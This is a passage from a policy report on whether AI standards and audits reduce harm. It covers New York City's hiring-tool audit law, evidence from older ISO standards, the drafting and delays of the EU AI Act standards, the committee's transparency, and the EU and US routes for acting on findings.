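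Missing data makes the published ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, while the most selected group had a rate of 50%. The first group's impact ratio is 0.9. Now suppose the audit left out another 50 applicants who also belong to that group. If the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate is 45/150, or 30%, and its ratio is 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 95/150, or about 63%, and the ratio is about 1.27.

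Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. The rules also allow test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit couldn't have measured how the tool treated people.

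#### What auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law didn't work well. Some blamed the phrase "substantially assist". Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

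The auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data and has no obligation to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women. The auditors also had little guidance on which data to use. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

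In the interviews, auditors did report that clients had started to document their AI systems and discuss how they used them, and that some had bought further help with managing AI. These benefits are changes in the companies' procedures, and the interviews can't show whether applicants gained from them. Auditors also have a commercial interest in saying that their work helped.

#### How the city enforced the law

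In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

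DCWP reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and the auditor's independence. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither review could have caught an employer that failed to publish a required one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. Since applicants often can't tell that a tool has ranked them, enforcement that relies on complaints will probably keep missing most violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and would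 gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

#### Where the chain broke

New York's law failed at the first step, covering the hazard, because employers could decide for themselves that it didn't apply to their tools. Stricter enforcement wouldn't have been enough to get hazards fixed, because the law required an employer that found serious bias to publish the finding but not to change anything.

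That doesn't prove the law had no effect on discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This may have helped or hurt its applicants, depending on whether its recruiters are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters. To measure the effect, an evaluator could have sent matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and a similar city, before and after July 2023, and compared the changes in how often each demographic group got an interview. It is now too late to collect the data from before July 2023.

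### What older standards achieved

Researchers have studied standards for quality and environmental management for decades and found some benefits. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became more likely to report no workplace injuries, but the total cost of injuries didn't clearly fall. The clearest gains were commercial, which isn't surprising because ISO 9001 is about consistent products.

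The same two researchers, with Johnson, found a stronger effect on injuries in a 2012 study of government safety inspections in California. Inspectors had chosen workplaces in hazardous industries at random, which largely removes the problem of self-selection. Compared with similar uninspected workplaces, injury rates at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Unlike ISO 9001 auditors, the inspectors looked for hazards to workers and could order employers to remove them.

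ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, sets no limits on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and still found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after allowing for differences between the facilities that joined and those that didn't. By contrast, King and Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that then had no outside certification or real penalties, improved more slowly than non-members. Outside audits may explain the difference, though the two schemes also differed in other ways.

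Whether an audit works can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. New York's employers also hire their own auditors, but the Gujarat factories had a legal limit to meet, so honest readings exposed them to penalties.

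Information security has weaker evidence. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance, but careful organisations are probably more likely to seek the certificate. Edelman (2011), by contrast, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from the seal. Much of the research on the standard ISO/IEC 27001 is about profits and reasons for adoption rather than whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

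These results transfer best to ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same basic structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. Companies that adopt it may well become better organised, and some may reduce harms they already know how to measure. Assuming the same for standards on bias or accuracy would be much riskier. Potoski and Prakash could study emissions because both certified and uncertified American factories had to report them. Nobody collects comparable figures on wrongful rejections by hiring tools. An AI provider can also replace its model overnight and keep the same certificate, whereas a factory's equipment changes slowly.

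### What incident data can show

Incident databases look like an obvious way to fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, and the OECD has a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the first of these for 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. That doesn't mean AI became 56% more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

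recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × chance that somebody records the harm

If people use a tool twice as often and harmful incidents rise from 100 to 150, the tool has become safer per use. Aviation authorities can account for changes in use because they know how many hours aircraft fly. Few AI companies publish comparable figures on how often people use their systems for a given purpose.

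A standard that reduces incidents can still raise the number recorded if it also improves reporting. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and reports 30% of them. It adopts a standard that requires better logging, and the next year it has 70 incidents and reports 60% of them. Recorded incidents rise from 30 to 42, although actual incidents have fallen by 30%. Difference-in-differences would still make the standard look harmful, because the reporting rate changes only among the adopters.

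Visible harms are also more likely to be recorded than hidden ones. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian will probably make the news, but a CV-ranking tool can reject thousands of people without anyone noticing. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over software that rejected more than 200 older applicants. A database that counts events would record this as one incident.

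Incident data is more useful for finding out what a standard has missed. An evaluator could take 100 recorded incidents and judge whether following the standard would have prevented each one. If it would have prevented only 20, the standard would do little to prevent incidents like the other 80, however many companies adopted it. The 20 are an upper estimate, because companies don't always follow standards properly. Incident reports can also show how a failure unfolded and whether it keeps happening. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System uses voluntary reports from pilots in this way. NASA warns that these reports can't be used to work out how common a problem is, but the industry has still learned of many hazards from them.

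Evaluators can measure how common a harm is by collecting the data themselves. For example, they could send the same 500 invented job applications to the hiring tools of adopters and non-adopters, before and after a standard takes effect. The result wouldn't depend on complaints or press coverage.

Neither method helps much with catastrophes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a new standard halves it, the chance of ten years without one rises from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely if the standard had done nothing. Evaluators of such standards have to look at effects that come before harm, such as whether adopters' safeguards stop more of the attacks that testers try.

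## Is the way AI standards are written good enough?

Nobody has measured whether AI standards reduce harm, so deciding how far to trust one also requires looking at how it was written. The European standards for the AI Act matter most because the law gives them force. Work on them has been slow, though no slower than usual for European standards. Companies and consultancies hold a large share of the seats on the committee that writes them, and outsiders can't find out who argued for what.

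### From request to published standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. A harmonised standard normally goes through seven stages, the later of which CEN and CENELEC describe in an annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman:

1. The Commission consults interested groups and sends a request, which the standards bodies can accept or refuse.
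2. A technical committee, in this case JTC 21, assigns each document to a working group, whose experts write a draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to comments from anyone interested, usually for 12 weeks, and vote on it. This is the public enquiry.
4. The working group goes through the comments and revises the draft.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard, and the national bodies adopt it as their own.
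7. The Commission checks the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Most of the delay comes from the second and fourth stages, where the experts have to reach consensus. They must keep trying to reconcile opposing views until no important party still firmly objects to a major point, even if not everyone agrees. A company with a product to protect or a consumer group can therefore hold up a clause for months.

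Discussing the comments also takes time. If an enquiry brings in 900 and the working group spends five minutes on each, it needs 75 hours, or almost nine months of weekly two-hour meetings.

### How the AI Act standards fell behind

On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025. The deadline was optimistic from the start, since the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts also had to start from a draft law that Parliament and the member states were still changing. The Commission replaced its request with an amended version in 2025, after the Act had become law.

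In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems mainly with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These problems affect the whole set of standards, so they take longer to fix than a badly worded clause.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October their technical boards adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The new target date was still too late for the original timetable, under which most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026.

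The Commission proposed postponing those rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and Parliament adopted the change in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The rules for systems in the Act's listed high-risk areas, such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. Mills notes that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

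### For and against the postponement

The argument for postponing the rules is that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Without the delay, companies could still have made their own case that they complied, but they might have had to redo the work when the standards came out. Biometric providers would have lost the option of assessing themselves.

Companies also need time to apply a standard after it is published. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations, including start-ups and larger AI providers, about the Act. Interviewees estimated that they would need at least 12 months to put a standard into practice, but under the timetable at that time they could expect six to eight.

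The case against the delay is that the people the Act protects have to wait. If the Rotterdam company's tool wrongly rejects 500 suitable applicants a year, as in the earlier example, it would wrongly reject about 670 during a 16-month delay. The EU has also applied a demanding law without waiting for harmonised standards before. When its data protection regulation took effect in 2018, there were none, and companies complied as best they could with guidance from regulators.

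Postponing the rules when standards are late can also give companies a reason to delay the standards. Under the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk rules would have started to apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final deadline in case that never happened. Each month of disagreement on the drafting committee could then have given the companies on it more time before the rules applied. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which removes most of that incentive, though companies have now seen that a late standard can postpone a law.

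The delay also left the substance of the high-risk rules largely intact. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained more time. Raposo is a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same criticism.

The extra time may not be enough. EN 18286, the quality management standard, received its citation in October 2026, about a year after it went to public enquiry. The drafts on data and bias were due to enter enquiry in September 2026. At the same pace, they would receive their citations around September 2027, leaving the Rotterdam company about three months to apply them. On balance, a postponement was reasonable for small firms and biometric providers, but it is harder to justify for large companies that could have made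 their own case for compliance. Regulators could have given small firms and biometric providers some leniency without suspending the rules for everyone.

### What the October 2025 shortcuts gained and cost

The exceptional measures included two shortcuts. CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well.

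A small group can settle wording in an afternoon that a full working group might discuss for weeks, and skipping the final vote saves a few months. Several drafts had been through public enquiry by August 2026, but nobody can say how many would have got that far without these shortcuts.

People who comment at the enquiry lose the most. If the national bodies approve a draft and skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with their comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability organisation points out that the bias draft lets a company test for sex discrimination and ignore disability. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, companies will follow the faulty version until JTC 21 revises it, which could take years. In the meantime, the Commission could cite that version and give it legal effect.

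Using a small group also limits who can shape the text. Choosing experts who are already active is sensible when time is short, but it favours organisations that can afford to take part. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups see each draft and can make final comments before the enquiry, which remains open to everyone. They say they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has warned more generally that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

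Other changes save time with fewer drawbacks. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that JTC 21 set strict time limits for resolving comments, and that the Commission will assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. The Commission used to rely on outside consultants for this, and it says that serious faults often surfaced only when a standard was ready for citation. An early check lets the drafters correct them while they are still working on the text.

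The Commission regards slow standard-setting as one of the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to speed up the whole system. It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to support their claims of conformity, and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first AI standards. Even a four-year process starting in May 2023 would have ended in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's original date for the high-risk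 rules.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint most of the experts in JTC 21. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which gives large companies an advantage. An expert who spends one day a week on standards uses 2% of a ten-person company's working time and 0.002% of a 10,000-person company's.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Several corporate members came from large American technology companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

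The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It had no official figures, but it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two findings may differ mainly in how they count consultants. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants, and 45 people from universities, public bodies and civil society. Business has 55% of the seats if the consultants count as corporate, but 40% if they count as independent. A consultant whose main client is a technology company should probably count as corporate, but identifying such consultants requires knowing who their clients are. The questionnaire may also have missed experts who chose not to answer.

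Neither count measures influence. An expert who writes the first draft of a clause will usually shape it more than one who attends twice a year. National bodies, not individual experts, vote on the finished standard. A large company can try to influence several of those votes by placing employees on the national committees that advise on them.

#### Smaller firms

The organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed said that large companies and consultancies dominated the committees, so start-ups had little say in the standards, yet the cost of complying would fall most heavily on them. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over dozens of products, while a start-up may have only one. Twenty-three organisations are too few to estimate the burden reliably, and AI providers have an interest in describing it as heavy. But almost any small firm would have fewer products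 over which to spread its fixed costs.

Small firms do have a representative in Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This position is more influential than the membership figures suggest. SMEunited, another small business association, fears that the October 2026 proposal would limit small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a release that SMEunited sponsored.

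#### Civil society

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Inclusive AI Governance* in 2023, before most of the drafting had begun. It concluded that EU lawmakers were relying on technical standards to protect fundamental rights, although the committees writing them generally lacked expertise in those rights. Civil society organisations had more of that expertise but seldom took part, because the work took a lot of time, the procedures were obscure and funding was scarce. The institute recommended paying for a wider range of organisations to participate.

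Participation has improved since then. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and organisations such as the children's rights charity 5Rights and the equality-body network Equinet take part in drafting. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ETUC €366,000, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to batteries.

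Funding doesn't remove every obstacle to taking part in standards work. At a March 2026 hearing held by the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society (EESC, 2026), Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described financial barriers for civil society organisations and accessibility barriers for disabled people, particularly at national level. A committee writing rules on discrimination loses useful knowledge if disabled experts can't participate in its meetings.

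### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

Even with better representation, a standards committee may not be the right place to decide how much discrimination is tolerable, because voters can't remove its members. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry, points out that CEN and CENELEC will have to make discretionary as well as technical choices about how high-risk AI is designed and used.

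Moledo del Río therefore argued that the EU shouldn't outsource these standards to the standards bodies at all, and that an accountable body should develop them with balanced representation. ANEC takes a more moderate position and wants standards to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. It also wants clearer requests from the Commission, which would keep final responsibility for compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

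CEN and CENELEC reply that the process is already inclusive, and that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standardisation. That record was easy to set, because Europe had done little work on AI standards before JTC 21 began in 2021. The Commission argues more convincingly that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. A lawyer may know what discrimination is without knowing which errors a CV-ranking tool makes or how to measure them.

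But expertise in measurement isn't enough to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires drafters to use clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting the law. For a standard on bias, these two criteria conflict. Drafters who set a maximum gap of, say, three percentage points have interpreted the law's ban on discrimination, but if they set no maximum, each provider has to choose its own.

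The Commission could avoid the conflict by setting such limits, as Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, and ANEC proposes something similar. Either approach would work only if the Commission put the limits in its requests, before drafting starts, because a committee that receives a vague request has to decide the rest itself.

### What outsiders can see

The public can read little of what happens in JTC 21. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved in the work. Participants may not reveal who said what, or whom the speaker works for, without consent, unless the official minutes already record it. The committee has a public website, and its inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. They say this is more than they usually do for other standards.

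Some confidentiality is useful. An engineer may be more willing to admit that her company's product fails a proposed test if the remark won't appear in the press. But confidentiality also protects a lobbyist who argues for a weaker test.

#### The Ombudsman's case

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened case 1974/2025 that September. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release the minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

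The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was also concerned that the Commission had earlier said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, where the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work.

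In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and review the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could explain the law but not write the standards. But the Commission refused to apply its expert group rules. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

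That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rules, but it doesn't apply to disclosure. A Microsoft employee could contribute just as much technical knowledge if the public knew where she worked.

The Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This is plausible for a nearly finished draft, which a customer might read instead of buying the standard, but much less plausible for a list of the experts' employers, which could not replace the standard.

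Anjinho announced her decision on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it subjects their standards to meaningful review, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office titled its news item *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

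The decision clears only the Commission, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC. The Commission doesn't have to follow her suggestions, so Corporate Europe Observatory got official support for more openness but no right to see any documents.

#### Free access to finished standards

Outsiders have a stronger right to see a standard once it has legal effect. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them.

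The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards. EN 18286 was cited in October 2026, so it should now be available to anyone who asks, including rejected job applicants and start-ups that can't afford to buy many standards. The October 2026 proposal would also create online repositories, so that people wouldn't have to ask. Standards bodies would then need to replace the income they lose, perhaps through public funding or higher membership fees. Higher fees could make it even harder for small organisations to take part.

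The ruling doesn't settle who may see the drafts. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover them because a draft has no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Until a court settles the question of access, the public enquiry is the main opportunity for outsiders to read a draft before it can acquire legal force. For the six delayed AI drafts, the enquiry may come too late for outsiders to change the first edition.

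## How do findings become recommendations, and who acts on them?

A finding that a standard falls short has an effect only when someone with power over the standard, or the law behind it, decides to act. In the EU, the European Commission makes most of those decisions and can use a different power at each stage of a standard's development and use. The United States has no comparable procedure for AI standards, so a finding there has an effect only if an agency or a member of Congress takes it up.

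### The route in the EU

If a researcher finds that the European standard on bias lets a provider compare men with women but ignore disability, her options depend on what stage of development the standard has reached.

The easiest time to prevent the fault is before drafting starts, when the European Commission writes its request. The amended request of 2025 calls for detailed technical specifications of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act, and the Commission wants each standard to show clearly which requirement each specification covers. If the request also listed the groups that a bias test must compare, a draft that left out disability would clearly not comply. The Act's recitals, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, encourage the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, and the AI Board, which represents the member states,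 before it issues a request.

Once a draft exists, the researcher can comment through her national standards body during the public enquiry. She can also write to the Commission, whose own officials assess the AI drafts.

#### Citation and formal objection

When CEN and CENELEC deliver the finished standard, the Commission can cite it, refuse to cite it, or cite it with a restriction. Smith points out that the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements named in the citation notice, so a restriction withholds it from part of the standard. In 2015, after a formal objection, the Commission restricted a standard for earth-moving machinery. Its notice excluded the clause on how well the driver can see, so manufacturers could no longer rely on that clause to show that they met the law. A similar notice for the bias standard could state that following it doesn't show compliance for disability.

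A formal objection is the way to challenge a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited or is about to cite. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, only a member state or the European Parliament can make one. The objector must explain in detail why the standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults experts and must notify interested parties before it decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Its notification form, *A Notification under Article 12 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), has a category for such objections. The researcher can't object herself, so she would have to persuade a government ministry or the Parliament to do it.

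#### Common specifications

The Commission can also write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. *Article 41*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, allows this only if two conditions hold. The Commission must have requested a standard and been let down in one of four ways:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards arrived late
- they don't do enough about fundamental rights
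- they don't comply with the request

The Official Journal must also contain no citation of a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a citation within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could argue that it meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because most drafts are well advanced. The Act's recitals, in the copy published by Springlex, add that the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before treating a delay as a reason to step in.

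On a natural reading of the second condition, once the Commission cites a weak standard on bias, it cannot replace that standard with common specifications, even if the standard neglects fundamental rights. Somebody would first have to get the citation withdrawn. The researcher's finding is therefore much more useful before the Commission cites the standard than afterwards.

Article 41 also has gaps. It covers the requirements for high-risk systems but not the provider's quality management, so the Commission couldn't use it to replace EN 18286. It extends to general-purpose models only after the Commission has requested standards for them. According to the European Parliament, the Commission still hadn't done so in October 2026.

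Following common specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it has to repeal the overlapping specifications. A member state that thinks the specifications fall short of the law can ask the Commission to amend them.

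Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, questions whether the process for adopting common specifications would be as open and consensual as ordinary standardisation. The AI Act partly addresses this concern by requiring the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum and obtain the approval of a committee of member states. But neither step gives the public 12 weeks to comment on a draft, as a public enquiry normally does. It is reasonable for the Commission to fill a gap with common specifications when the standards bodies have failed to do so, but using them to avoid a disagreement with those bodies is a poor choice.

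#### Scheduled reviews

Some faults are in the Act rather than in a standard. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, the Commission must report on whether the Act needs new high-risk areas, more transparency duties or better supervision. In that report, it must pay particular attention to the harmonised standards and common specifications. It must also complete a full evaluation of the Act by August 2029, and then repeat both reports every four years.

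The rules for hiring tools and other listed uses will have applied for only eight months by August 2028 and 20 months by August 2029. The rules for AI in regulated products will have only just started by August 2028. Both reports will therefore have little evidence about harm unless somebody collects baseline data before December 2027.

Lawmakers can act on findings without waiting for a review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk rules, also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also turned two findings about assessment into duties for the European Commission. Manufacturers of products such as medical devices had faced duplicate testing and paperwork under two sets of rules, so the Commission must now request standards that help them comply with both. The Commission must also publish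 its assessment of whether codes of practice, including the one for general-purpose models, are adequate. If it finds the code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it may set binding common rules instead.

#### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The Advisory Forum, made up of companies, small businesses, civil society and academics, can give opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. CEN and CENELEC are permanent members, so the Commission also consults them when it asks the forum about replacing a standard they were late to deliver. Uuk reports that the forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, where it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI company. The meeting came three and a half years after the Commission's first request for standards, so the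 new request on joint compliance may be the first that the forum has a real chance to influence.

The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts and mainly advises on general-purpose models. It can help the EU's AI Office develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods, so it is a sensible place to send evidence that a popular test is invalid. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert doesn't oblige the AI Office to act, but it can lead the Commission to demand information or evaluate the model. The panel has no formal role in approving harmonised standards.

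| Step | Who decides | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Made in 2023 and amended in 2025; none for general-purpose models by October 2026 |
| Assessment of drafts | Commission | In use since at least February 2025 |
| Citation | Commission | One standard, EN 18286, in October 2026 |
| Formal objection | Commission, after a member state or Parliament objects | None publicly known |
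| Common specifications | Commission, with a committee of member states | Still unavailable in July 2026 |
| Scheduled review | Commission reports; Parliament and member states may amend the Act | First major reports due in 2028 and 2029 |

The Commission has so far used the ordinary steps but none of the corrective ones. With only one standard cited, it has had little to correct, so nobody knows yet how it would respond to a good objection.

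### Zero drafts in the United States

NIST can't cite or restrict a standard, but it can influence the text that standards bodies start from. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed first texts that a standards body can take up and develop. NIST says people had repeatedly told it that AI standards take too long and that the committees lack many kinds of expertise they need. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, since a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST's solution is to collect a wide range of views before the formal process begins.

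For each topic, NIST publishes a concept paper and collects comments. It then writes a draft, revises it after further comments, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment by email, and the comments become part of the public record. The researcher who found the gap on disability could therefore propose a clause without joining a committee.

The pilot covers two topics. A draft on documentation, released in July 2026 with comments due by 16 September, lists the information developers should or could publish about their models and datasets. The other draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline in August. It will offer a general framework without specific test methods, so it won't specify which bias test a hiring tool should pass.

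After 17 months, NIST's project page recorded no submission to a standards body, so the promised gain in speed remains untested. This doesn't mean the project has failed, because writing a good text takes time and the formal process might have taken longer to reach the same point. A standards body may also reject a zero draft or change it heavily, and comments that NIST accepted could be lost as a result.

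### H.R. 8819

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8819, is a bill that would give NIST a more direct role in finding gaps in standards. It covers AI that federal agencies use or buy, except in national security systems. NIST would look for gaps in existing and forthcoming voluntary standards for testing such AI, then bring interested parties together to help develop the missing ones. It would also write its own standards and guidelines and send those that were ready to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make them binding on agencies.

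The bill would also require NIST to periodically assess whether its standards and guidelines work, and to revise them where appropriate. Standards bodies rarely do this, so this requirement could be as valuable as the gap analysis.

The timetable is weak. NIST would have to send the analysis and a plan to two congressional committees within 90 days of completing the analysis, but the bill sets no date for starting or finishing it. The work also depends on Congress providing money, and if the money never came, the 90-day period would never begin.

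Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 8819 on 14 May 2026 with one Republican and one other Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to its science committee, which had taken no recorded action by July. Lieu also offered the bill as an amendment to H.R. 8800, the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee sent H.R. 8800 to the House under a structured rule, so members could vote only on the amendments the committee had selected. H.R. 8819 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

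### What became of the NTIA's recommendations

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, published eight recommendations on AI accountability in its March 2024 *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report bases them on more than 1,400 public comments. The table compares each recommendation with what happened afterwards.

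| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Create guidelines for AI audits and auditors | NIST has drafted guidance on testing, but there is no federal certification standard for AI auditors |
| Improve standard disclosures about AI systems | NIST's draft on documentation covers this subject; it is voluntary and unfinished |
| Recommend how liability rules should apply to AI | No joint recommendations from federal agencies are publicly known |
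| Invest in people and tools, including a National AI Research Resource | The resource had already begun as a pilot in January 2024; members of Congress reintroduced a bill in 2025 to make it permanent |
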